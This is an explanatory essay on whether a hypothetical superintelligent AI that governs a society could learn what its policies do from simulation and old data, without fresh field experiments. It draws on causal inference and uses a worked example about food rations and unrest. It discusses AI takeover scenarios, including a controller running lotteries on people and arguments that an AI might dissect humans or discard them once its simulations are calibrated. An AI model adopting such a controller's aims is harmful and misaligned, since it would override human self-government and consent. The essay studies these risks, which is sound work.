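# Could a superintelligent controller replace field experiments with simulation and prior data?

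## What a controller loses when it learns only from a world it steers

Governments, firms and doctors learn what their actions do partly by comparing people who got different treatments. An AI that ran a society, which we call a controller, would find such comparisons harder to get because it would decide who got which treatment. Its decisions would set the conditions under which most people act, through prices, rations, policing or the ranking of what they read. No controller exists, but what one could learn matters to AI safety because it affects whether a very capable system would still need people whose behaviour it had not arranged. The tools for answering this question come mostly from statistics and economics.

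The treatment effect of an action is the difference it makes to an outcome, compared with not taking it. Imbens (2022), in *Causality in Econometrics*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, writes this in the notation of the statistician Donald Rubin. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(E) with the treatment and Y(C) without it, and the effect is Y(E) − Y(C). One of the two is always missing, because nobody can both get the treatment and go without it at the same time. Better sensors cannot supply the missing outcome, so every estimate of an effect has to infer it from other data, usually from other people's outcomes.

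It is hard to find the right people to compare with those in a programme. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Understanding Development and Poverty Alleviation* (2019), splits the raw difference in outcomes between people in a programme and people outside it into the programme's average effect and selection bias, which is the difference that would have existed without the programme. A field experiment removes this bias by using chance to decide which real people or systems get which treatment. In the Academy's usage, the participants also go on making choices in their normal surroundings.

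The economist Michael Kremer and his colleagues began running such trials in Kenyan schools in the mid-1990s. Theory can identify an incentive without giving its size, so it cannot settle, for instance, whether hiring contract teachers helps pupils more per dollar than cutting class sizes. Trials could settle this, and the evidence favored hiring contract teachers and was mixed at best for smaller classes.

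The draw supplies exogenous variation, which means differences in treatment that do not depend on the circumstances that also affect the outcome. Such variation can also arise outside experiments. *Reflections on the 2021 Nobel Memorial Prize* (Ackermans, 2023) recounts how Joshua Angrist used numbers from the Vietnam War draft lottery, which the United States based on birth dates, to separate the effect of military service on earnings from other differences between veterans and non-veterans. *Answering causal questions using observational data* (Nobel Prize Committee, 2021) acknowledges that cost, ethics and practicality rule out trials on many questions in the social sciences. Social scientists therefore rely heavily on events like the draft lottery.

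When a treatment is chosen in response to circumstances that also affect the outcome, their effects mix with the treatment's, which is called confounding. Imbens gives the example of a fish market, where prices move because buyers and sellers respond to the day's conditions, so comparing high-price days with low-price days does not reveal the demand curve. Competent decisions can make the problem worse. Some hospitals used to send pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the care was so good that a program trained on their records predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often, but because of the care, so a hospital that relied on the prediction and sent them home could have killed them. A controller would likewise be learning from outcomes shaped by its own decisions in most of what it managed.

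### Rations and unrest

Suppose a controller uses extra food rations to calm unrest. Unrest in a district is an index Y, with zero set at some past average, and

Y = 2 + aR + bX

where R = 1 if the district is tense and X = 1 if it gets the extra rations (both are otherwise 0). The truth is a = 10 and b = −4: tension adds ten points and rations take four away. The controller does the sensible thing and sends rations to every tense district and to no other, so X equals R everywhere.

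Tense districts then show 2 + 10 − 4 = 8 and calm ones show 2. Unrest is six points higher in districts with rations, so a careless analyst would conclude that they are harmful. A careful analyst would compare tense districts with and without rations, but every tense district has rations. Because X = R, the equation reduces to Y = 2 + (a + b)R, and the data determine only the sum a + b = 6.

| Belief about a and b | Tense, with rations | Calm, without | Forecast for tense districts if rations stop |
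|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10, b = −4 (true) | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| a = 7, b = −1 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| a = 6, b = 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| a = 0, b = 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

All four beliefs fit the record perfectly, but their predictions of what would happen if the rations stopped differ by up to ten points. Data from a million more districts would pin down the sum to many decimal places but would not show which belief is right. The effect is not identified, meaning that the data and stated assumptions allow more than one value for it, however much data there is. Positivity fails here, a condition that Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, state as a non-zero chance of the action for every combination of confounding variables in the population.

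The controller faces this problem even though it has recorded tension without error and knows its own rule. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a general version for predictive models whose outputs affect the people they concern, such as a credit score that sets the interest rate on a loan. If the output is a fixed function of the recorded features, researchers cannot separate its effect from theirs using the data, much as in a regression on two perfectly correlated variables. The same problem arises when researchers evaluate AI agents. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) considers an agent that failed at a task and might have succeeded with a better step. If the agent's policy effectively never takes that step, "no amount of observational data recovers the quantity".

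A lottery can separate a from b. If the controller randomly picks twenty of forty tense districts to go without rations, and the served districts average 8 while the others average 12, then b = −4 and a = 6 − b = 10. Real districts are noisier than this, but if other influences scatter unrest with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two groups of twenty has a standard error of about 0.95, which is small enough to tell −4 from zero. Unrest is four points higher in twenty districts while the trial runs, and whether that is justified depends on which decisions rely on b. The equation also assumes that rations work equally well in calm districts. If they don't, the calm districts need their own lottery.

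Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove the matching positive result, that randomness in the rule makes it possible to identify the effect of any output the rule had a chance of giving. They also describe ways to identify effects without randomness, using assumptions about the shape of the relationship. They observe that regulation currently prevents lenders from setting interest rates at random. A controller would face no regulator, so it would be freer to randomise than any existing institution, though whether it would need to is an open question.

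Armies have faced the ration question in practice. Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2008), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, model a government that mixes services and coercion to minimise violence, which is close to the controller's position. They conclude from data on Iraq that better services, especially smaller projects, reduced insurgent violence. Child, in *Hearts and minds cannot be bought*, found no discernible effect of reconstruction spending on violence in Afghanistan between 2005 and 2009. The two wars differed in so many ways that both results could be right. Afghanistan also offers experimental evidence, as Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2011) drew on a field experiment there in *Winning Hearts and Minds through Development Aid*.

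### Predictions that change what they predict

Unlike the ration equation, a society may change while the controller studies it, because a prediction or policy can change the outcomes it is about. This effect is called performativity. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy it described. Similarly, a platform prominently displays a video it expects a viewer to like, which makes the viewer more likely to click on it, and drivers fill a road that a traffic service reports as clear. Accurate prediction is still possible. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and in parallel Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication. But accuracy is then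 no longer good evidence of understanding, because a system can reduce its error either by learning how people behave or by steering them toward behavior that its model happens to predict correctly. Retraining on the results can settle at a point where the model looks optimal on the data that its own use produces, even though a better model exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers.

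In the ration case, too, a controller can keep confirming its own error. If it believed a = 7 and b = −1, it would keep sending rations as long as they were cheap. It would see 8 and 2, exactly as it expected, and continue to underrate the rations fourfold. A controller that instead believed b = 6 would stop the rations, see 12 where it had forecast 2, and have strong grounds for suspecting its model. So the errors most likely to last are those that leave the current policy looking best.

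### The bearing on AI risk

If nothing can make up for the lost comparisons, then the more of a society a controller manages by fixed rule, the less it can find out about what other rules would do. It would then have a reason to leave some human behaviour unmanaged. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a different way of losing information, in which autocrats prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones. A controller could receive only honest reports and still not know b.

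Elon Musk, describing his company xAI's plans in 2023, said that a maximally curious AI would be pro-humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not". Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) questions whether leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it, and suggests that an AI might do better to dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and then run simulations. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, likewise argues that keeping humans happy and free is an inefficient way to produce truths. On the same site, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* adds that an AI could test hypotheses without anything like curiosity, and that humans would almost never be the most fascinating minds it could study.

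These replies deal with curiosity better than they deal with the controller's problem. A controller needs to know how people respond because it governs them, and as long as its goals depend on what people do, studying more fascinating minds is no substitute. If its goals don't depend on people, ignorance about them doesn't hinder it, so the argument doesn't protect them. Even where the argument applies, it protects people less than one might hope. Unmanaged behaviour does supply variation, but as in the fish market, that variation is mixed up with people's own reasons for acting. A lottery gives cleaner evidence, and a controller could run lotteries on people whom it otherwise managed closely. Those people would still need to make real choices in ordinary surroundings, or the results would not carry over to ordinary life. This gives the controller some reason to leave room for choice, but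 no reason to be kind.

The forum post *AI Needs Us?* makes the hopeful argument that a superintelligence that wanted knowledge would have to keep people around to observe, because a model is not the thing it models and a human life may have no description shorter than itself. One commenter answers that an AI that had successfully calibrated its simulations would have no further use for the people. The post concedes that coarse models are enough for routine tasks and rests its case on surprises, such as a small innovation or a cultural shift that makes the forecast wrong. This argument is stronger than the appeal to a perfect copy, because a controller does not need a copy of society and, in the ration case, needs only one number.

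### The replacement claim

The replacement claim is that a capable enough controller needs no new exogenous variation, so it could get such numbers without fresh trials. The controller would have prior data, meaning everything recorded before it took power, including the results of past experiments. It would also have a world model, which predicts what would follow from each action it might take, and it might have simulated people to question.

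Prior data could sometimes replace a field experiment. Suppose that ten years before the takeover, a truckers' strike kept rations out of half the tense districts, and which half had nothing to do with unrest. The old files would show unrest of 8 in the districts that got rations and 12 in those that didn't, so the controller could estimate b = −4 without assigning rations by lot. Extending this from one lucky strike to everything a controller might want to do requires six premises.

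1. The record holds enough information about the effects of new actions. The strike reveals what food does, while the controller may want to know about cash, or curfews, or a ration twice the size.
2. Relationships survive the change of regime. People who took food from a government they could vote out may respond differently to the same food from a controller they cannot remove.
3. People can be simulated. For actions that nobody has tried, artificial stand-ins must respond closely enough to real people to give the effect its right sign and rough size.
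4. Nothing decisive is missing from the record or unpredictable. A rumour that the flour is poisoned could swamp a four-point effect, and old ration files may hold no such rumour.
5. The record stays current. Food that calmed a hungry district may do little there after ten years of full shops.
6. The controller would notice an error. One that takes b for −1 and keeps its policy sees nothing amiss.

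The premises matter more for some actions than for others. Simulation matters most where history offers no close precedent, and the controller might manage without it when making a small change to an old policy. The ability to notice errors can also count against the claim it is meant to support. A controller that found its data out of date could often correct the problem with a quick trial, but it would then need new exogenous variation, contrary to the claim.

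The claim is also absolute, so it could be false without much consequence. A controller that needed one small lottery every decade would refute it, though the lottery would be almost no burden to the controller. For AI risk, how much fresh variation a controller would need, and how often, matters more than whether it would need any. So does how much real choice people would have to keep in order to supply that variation.

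## How much can be learned by thinking harder about existing data

The controller might make better use of the data it already had, even though it could not learn the effects of rations by adding more districts run by the same rule. Scientists have often missed answers in their own data, and a far more capable mind would miss fewer. If existing data contain most of what can be known about people, the controller could learn from them much of what we now learn from field experiments.

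### The case for thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the boldest version of this case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. After about seven weeks people have four million bits, which form one frame of a film of another universe. From a handful of frames, with later ones arriving ten years apart, people work out much of that universe's physics. They eventually trick the senders, who think far more slowly, into giving them internet access. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame.

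Progress in this story depends heavily on new data. After years of study, two theories of the first frame remain, and further thought does not settle which is right. The first 128 bits of the second frame are enough to settle it, and the third frame forces a major revision of the winning theory. The story is therefore better evidence that a strong mind could learn a lot from a little new data than that it could do without any. Yudkowsky also accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it.

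*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, written to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more practical argument. It compares research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster. Experiments are like the hour in the shop. But it argues that a fast thinker can shorten that hour too, by thinking of a quicker test, running many crude tests in parallel, or combining several tests and untangling the results afterwards. It can build equipment that experiments faster, such as a single bacterium engineered to make every drug on a list. Sometimes it can skip the test, either because old observations already contain the answer or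 because it can build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

Most of these methods reduce the resources that experiments require, which doesn't support the claim that a controller needs no experiments. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a current example, in which Anthropic's model Claude controls the laser pulses in an experiment on rubidium atoms and does a week of human work in a night. Only the last two methods, reusing old observations and building for every guess, would replace experiments.

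The controller doesn't need to know which guess is right if one design is good enough under all of them. If Anyone Builds It says that engineers gave the GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The controller could likewise keep sending rations, because it knows that tense districts with rations settle at 8 whatever b is. That is sensible while food is cheap. But if food runs short and the controller has to decide whether heating fuel would calm people more, no choice is safe under every guess. It could also try both options, as the engineers did, by sending rations to some tense districts and not to others, which would be a field experiment if it chose the districts at random.

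### Einstein and Mercury

The best historical example of learning from old data is the orbit of Mercury. Its closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein's theory produced the right figure. During a 1919 eclipse, Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues confirmed a new prediction of the theory, the amount by which the Sun bends passing starlight. If Anyone Builds It counts this as an eight-year wait for new data and argues that it held up no real progress, because the theory was already clearly correct. The wait was eight years only if counted from Einstein's first calculation in 1911, which gave half the true bending. He had corrected it by the end of 1915 without eclipse data, which strengthens the book's argument.

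Many physicists would still give the eclipse more weight. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) calls the Mercury result a postdiction, and holds that explaining a known result carries different weight from predicting a new one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that insisting on new observations is a crutch for people who fool themselves or cheat. They are right that the date of an observation makes no difference to the logic. Its weight as evidence for a theory depends on how much freedom the theory had to fit it.

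An observation can support a theory even if it was made before the theory was proposed. Astronomers once blamed a hidden planet for an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century. Suppose such a planet could equally well have produced any shift from 0 to 100 arcseconds, depending on its mass and orbit, while Einstein's theory allowed only 42 to 44. The observed shift then favours Einstein's theory by fifty to one, regardless of when it was measured. Machines, like people, can still be misled by chance matches. A controller that tried ten thousand models, each with a one in fifty chance of matching the record by luck, would find about two hundred that matched, so it would have to keep an accurate count of the failures.

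The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports an objection from Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. He argues that an AI that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have added an extra planet to explain Mercury's orbit, as astronomers did, because Newton's theory fit almost all the other data. He accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's starting assumptions. His objection is about inventing the hypothesis, which a superintelligence might be good at. If so, people had the data on Mercury but lacked the idea.

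Other discoveries may also have been possible earlier with existing knowledge. Gorelik (2023), in *Could Galileo Discover the Law of Universal Gravitation in 1611*, sketches a route to the law of gravity that needed only Galileo's knowledge and skills, half a century before Newton. AI systems now regularly find answers in mathematics and theoretical physics by reasoning from what is already known. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that Andrew Strominger and colleagues had stalled on a conjecture about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Without any new measurements, one OpenAI model proposed an answer and another proved it after running for twelve hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the proof and writing it up.

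### The objections from experiment

In *Thinkism*, published in The Technium in the same year as Yudkowsky's story, the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticizes the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he calls thinkism. Kelly argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. People can speed up a simulation of a cell, but they have to test it against real cells, which grow at their own pace. He agrees that AI would accelerate science and ask questions that no human would ask.

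Kelly mocked as fantasy the idea of an AI that solves protein folding in a few hours. The AI system AlphaFold has since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins well. It extracted far more from old experiments than Kelly expected, but it still needed those experiments, in which laboratories had measured more than a hundred thousand protein structures over decades.

The computational physicist who writes as titotal responded to the webcam claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons. More film would average out random gusts, but two apples side by side may also alter the flow of air so that it draws them together very slightly. That effect would be mixed with gravity's in every frame,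 so more film would not remove it. Henry Cavendish avoided this problem by building an apparatus that shut out the wind and using a 160 kg ball.

Other explanations also fit the film. The camera might be in a rocket that is speeding up, or the ground might pull on everything equally. Einstein built his theory on the fact that nobody inside a closed lift can distinguish gravity from acceleration, so a film shot inside the lift cannot reveal which is at work. titotal adds that both pictures in the essay, of an apple and of a field of grass, were computer graphics whose code contained no law of gravity of either kind. Defenders of the webcam claim reply that general relativity fits in under a kilobyte of code, while one image can contain megabytes, so there is plenty of data to single it out. But an image's file size doesn't measure how much it reveals about gravity, since a picture taken with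 the lens cap on also contains megabytes.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky said only that general relativity would be under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's theory, while titotal argues against the stronger claim that the film would make it likely. An AI can come up with a candidate theory by thinking, but to rank it higher it needs evidence that rival theories explain less well. titotal also expects that an AI given the same experiments as humanity would find the laws of physics "way, way faster", and that a real AI would have far more data than two frames.

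In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes asking how much additional intelligence helps with a task when other factors limit progress. These limits include data, the speed of the outside world, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them much except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In biology, he is more concerned about the quality of data than the quantity, because researchers rarely have measurements that isolate one effect from the thousands of others happening at the same time.

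Amodei is nevertheless very optimistic. He notes that scientists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He also expects AI to get around many of the other limits over time, but mostly by inventing instruments and running better experiments, and he warns against picturing it as only a tool for analysing data. His optimism therefore gives little support to the idea that a controller could stop experimenting.

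*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) considers the argument that noise sets an upper limit on intelligence. Small errors in a forecaster's starting data grow with time, so looking further ahead can take exponentially more measurements. Sotala accepts this but replies that humans may still be far below the limit. He cites a forecasting tournament in which the best participants, called superforecasters, beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year, while the other participants scored 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead.

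This is good evidence that people get too little out of what they know. But forecasters in the tournament predicted what would happen, such as whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. A controller also needs to know what would happen if it acted differently. In the ration example, it can forecast unrest perfectly under its current policy without knowing b.

### Too little computation and too little information

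Much of this dispute comes from confusing a shortage of computation with a shortage of information. More computation helps when the data determine an answer that nobody has worked out, as with Strominger's team. If Amodei is right, particle physicists have too little information, so several answers fit their data equally well and working longer does not help.

Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. Suppose the controller starts out thinking that the pair a = 7, b = −1 is three times as likely as the true pair, a = 10, b = −4. After it sees the record,

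posterior odds = prior odds × P(record | true pair) / P(record | rival pair)

Both pairs predict unrest of 8 in tense districts and 2 in calm ones, with the same scatter around those values. Any record that the current rule could produce is therefore equally probable under both pairs, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. The odds stay at three to one against the truth, however many districts the record covers and however long the controller analyzes it.

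The same record can provide strong evidence on other questions. A belief that a + b = 5 predicts unrest of 7 in tense districts. If other influences give unrest a standard deviation of 3, as before, data from two hundred tense districts would typically count against that belief by about 67,000 to 1. A lottery that leaves twenty tense districts without rations would distinguish the first two pairs almost as well, since one predicts 12 in those districts and the other 9. A typical result would favour the true pair by about 22,000 to 1, turning odds of three to one against it into more than 7,000 to 1 in its favour.

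Now suppose that the truckers' strike did happen, but the evidence is in forty thousand handwritten depot logs that nobody has matched to the unrest figures. A patient reader could recover b from the logs, so this controller is short of computation. Someone who has not read the logs could not tell the two situations apart.

A capable controller could sometimes prove which shortage it had. In the ration example, a line of algebra is enough, but the proof would be much harder with a real archive. On the most optimistic reading of Yudkowsky's argument, large archives hold many strikes that people have never noticed. Nobody knows how many, so we can't assume that every question has one.

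Tests of current AI in physics show a similar divide. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a Russian news report, describes fifty unpublished research problems that each take a leading expert most of a day. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved 49. In several cases the physicists first marked its answer wrong, then found the mistake was their own. It and every other model tested missed the remaining problem, which asked for the differential equation behind a given curve and whose wording allowed more than one answer. The problems tested the use of known methods rather than discovery, so the result is evidence about computation.

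Science 2.0 points out that physicists lack the experimental evidence to choose among candidate theories of quantum gravity, such as string theory and loop quantum gravity. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked with GPT-6 Astra on a new approach, using about 400 million tokens (the chunks of text that such models read and write). The approach reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes, and other physicists' reactions were mixed. Even if it holds up, it adds another candidate without supplying the experimental evidence needed to choose among them.

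### What a simulator can add

A controller might hope to avoid the problem by building a detailed simulation of the districts and stopping the rations there. Information theory sets a limit on this. Let θ be the unknown (here b), D the data, A the assumptions that the builders put in, and S the simulator together with everything it outputs. If the builders make S from D, A and random numbers that have nothing to do with θ, the data-processing inequality gives

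I(θ; S) ≤ I(θ; D, A)

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No simulator can carry more information about b than the data and assumptions behind it. Running it a million times gives a very precise estimate of what the simulator would do, and the precision says nothing about whether real districts would do the same.

In the ration example, suppose that before seeing the record the controller treats a and b as independent, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even an endless record would only fix a + b at 6, which cuts the standard deviation of b from 5 points to about 3.5. The controller gains exactly half a bit of information about b, and only because it already had some idea of a. Training a simulator on the record cannot raise this limit. A lottery with forty districts would yield about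 2.4 bits.

The assumptions can carry a lot of information. If Anyone Builds It mentions AI systems that learn to pilot robots partly or wholly in simulation. This works because engineers write the laws of motion into the simulator, and those laws came from centuries of experiments on real objects. A programmer who knew that tension adds 10 points could also write that into the simulation of the districts, and b = −4 would follow, but the programmer would need to have learned the 10-point figure somewhere.

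The inequality also has a limitation, because mutual information ignores how much computation is needed to use the information. A number that is the product of two large primes determines both of them, so it contains full information about its factors, even if no computer on Earth could find them. In *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020), Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that accounts for computation by considering only the prediction methods a reasoner can actually run. Usable information is how much the data improve the best predictions the reasoner can make with those methods, where each prediction is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

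Usable information, unlike mutual information, can grow through processing. Someone who factors the number and writes down the primes creates usable information for everyone who couldn't factor it. Similarly, a simulation can turn forty thousand depot logs into a forecast that a planner can use, or work out how ten million households with known habits would affect the price of bread. This is a strong reason to expect a lot from simulation. But as long as the reasoner's best guess without data was already sound, usable information cannot exceed the mutual information in the original data and assumptions. Without the strike or something like it, that limit is still half a bit for b.

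### Whether simplicity could decide

When several theories fit the data equally well, a reasoner can still prefer the simplest. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis and halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it. This preference has worked well in physics. It favours one law for apples and planets over separate laws for each, and it would have counted against the proposed planet Vulcan, which required an extra mass and orbit.

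A preference for simplicity gives the wrong answer when applied to the ration record alone. The simplest of the four beliefs is a = 6, b = 0, under which rations do nothing and the model needs one fewer number. By Bayes' rule, the record can never shift that preference. If the controller acted on that belief and stopped the rations to save money, unrest in tense districts would rise from 8 to 12.

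A better version would apply the preference for simplicity to everything the controller knows. The theory that food calms hungry people everywhere is simpler than one that makes an exception for these districts, so the preference counts heavily against b = 6, where food causes unrest, and it also counts against b = 0. This could well settle the sign of the effect, but it helps much less in estimating the size, because a program that contains −4 is no longer than one that contains −1.

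Physics has the same gap. A preference for simple theories can favour an inverse-square force, but it does not give the strength of gravity, which Cavendish had to measure. One measurement is enough for physicists because the constant is the same everywhere. The effect of rations, however, may differ between two neighbouring towns because of a respected priest or a bad harvest, and may differ again a year later. Even a reasoner that knew every law of physics and had unlimited computing power would need to observe such facts, or something that depended on them. How much a controller could infer about one town's response therefore depends on how closely that town resembles places where the existing data already contain the right kind of variation.

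## When old data determine the effect of a new action

Even if a controller cannot learn the effects of rations from its own records, it may be able to learn them from older ones. Before it took power, people ran trials, changed policies and made mistakes, and much of what they learned may still hold. Causal inference researchers have worked out fairly exactly when old results determine the effect of an action in a new setting. Their results support the replacement claim more than one might expect, but each depends on assumptions that usually cannot be checked by observation alone.

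### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns how one thing goes with another, such as how often patients who take a drug survive. This is P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among cases where x happened. Doing concerns what would follow if somebody brought x about, which Pearl writes as P(y | do(x)). Imagining concerns how a past case would have gone otherwise, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places machine learning from recorded examples at the level of seeing and multi-armed bandits, which are programs that try options and track the payoffs, at the level of doing.

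The levels can give conflicting answers. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which patients who take a drug are 43 percentage points more likely to survive than patients who don't. The doctors in the example know their patients and mostly give the drug to those it helps. Of the patients who went without it and survived, about nine in ten would have died if they had taken it. If an administrator trusted the hospital's records and gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody got it.

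A controller can forecast unrest under its present policy from observations. It wants to use those observations to infer b, the effect on unrest of intervening to change rations.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this step is almost never possible from observations alone. They describe the world with a causal model, a set of mechanisms that each produce one variable from other variables and from background factors outside the model. A full causal model determines the answer to every question at all three levels. Two levels collapse into one for a given model if every other model that matches it at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. By the causal hierarchy theorem, the models where this happens have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. The result is even stronger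 between seeing and doing, where every model has a rival that produces the same observations but different effects.

In one of their examples, half of all patients get a treatment, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. If two unrelated coin flips decide who gets treated and who recovers, the treatment has no effect. But the same records would also fit a rival explanation, in which the treatment could cure a quarter of the patients but the doctors' rule happened never to give it to them. Treating everyone would then raise recovery from one half to three quarters.

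Extra computing power and data help no more here than with the ration record, because, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out, Pearl's levels are unrelated to the scales computer scientists use to rank how hard problems are. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) use different mathematics to reach a conclusion like the theorem's. They show that the models that permit substantive causal inference without assumptions form a "meager" set, a topologist's term for a negligible one. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that in a family of simple models with n yes-or-no variables, the extra information needed to state the effects of interventions can grow with n², even after infinite observation. A controller that tracked ten times as many variables could therefore be missing about a hundred times as many bits.

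The theorem does not rule out replacing field experiments, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against treating it as a general impossibility result. It implies that predicting the effect of an action requires some causal knowledge, but that knowledge can be old. The controller's prior data include decades of randomised trials, natural experiments like the draft lottery, and much ordinary causal knowledge, such as the fact that this week's rations cannot have changed last year's harvest. In parts of physics and molecular biology, scientists know the mechanisms well enough to compute the effect of an action directly. The theorem also guarantees only that some effects cannot be determined from observational data alone, and those need not include the ones the controller has to predict.

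Researchers can often recover part of the causal structure from observations too. They usually do this by assuming faithfulness, which means that two things that look unrelated are unrelated, rather than connected by opposite effects that cancel. This is reasonable for much of nature, where nobody arranges for effects to cancel, but much less reasonable for a society under a competent controller. If rations removed all ten points of unrest that tension adds, tense districts with rations would show 2 + 10 − 10 = 2, the same as calm ones. Unrest would then look unrelated to both tension and rations because the policy worked.

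### Carrying a result to a new population

The most useful theory for the controller's purposes deals with moving a trial's result to a population in which nobody can run trials. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this transportability. Their standard example is a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect at each age. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall effect in New York may differ. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, however, the answer for New York is

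P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

where z is age, the sum runs over all ages, and the star marks New York. The first factor comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from a census. Pearl and Bareinboim call an equation like this a transport formula.

A controller could use old data to calculate the effect of rations in a society that has never existed before, without a new trial. Suppose that trials before the takeover found that rations changed unrest by −6 points in towns and −2 points in the country. In a population split evenly between the two, the average effect is 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × (−2) = −4. If the controller then resettles people until 80% live in towns, the average becomes 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × (−2) = −5.2. This result is correct if the effects within towns and within the country haven't changed.

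Resettlement could easily change the effects of rations in town and country. Suppose living in a town matters only because most townspeople buy their food. Rations cut unrest by 7 points among people who buy food and by 1 point among those who grow it. Five in six townspeople are buyers, against one in six country people, which gives the effects the trials found, −6 in town and −2 in the country. The controller then moves a representative group of country people into town, where they keep growing vegetables on allotments. The effect in towns shrinks from −6 to −4.5. Half the population still buys its food, so the true average effect is still −4, not the controller's figure of −5.2.

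Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with an example about language skills. Suppose the Los Angeles trial recorded skill but not age, and skill matters only as a sign of age. If New Yorkers have different skills because they are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. If the two populations are the same age and New Yorkers learn the language younger, the Los Angeles average applies to New York unchanged. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so choosing the right formula requires knowing why the populations differ.

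Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in selection diagrams. An analyst first draws arrows from causes to effects, then adds a square with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. An analyst who leaves out a square is claiming that the mechanism is the same in both. In the town and country calculation, a square points at where people live, but none points at unrest, because the local effects are assumed to be unchanged. If every variable needs a square, the old trials don't help, and the analyst has to estimate the effect from observations of the new population alone.

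*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a mechanical procedure that takes a finished selection diagram and returns a correct transport formula whenever one exists. The paper also proves that a formula exists unless the diagram contains a certain pattern of arrows. Because the procedure is complete, a superintelligence with the same diagram and the same kinds of data could not transport an effect that the procedure fails to transport. It could still do better by drawing a better diagram or by justifying further assumptions, such as a straight-line relationship.

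Greater knowledge might give a controller a large advantage, because selection diagrams require more knowledge than ordinary causal diagrams, as Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge. They also suspect that researchers prefer to discuss threats to their conclusions publicly while keeping their assumptions private. A controller that had read every ration trial ever run could work out from differences in their results that the effect depended on whether people bought food. It would then record who bought food, and its answer after the resettlement would be −4. But this would work only if the old trials varied enough to distinguish the effect of buying food from that of living in town, so the information would still come from past variation.

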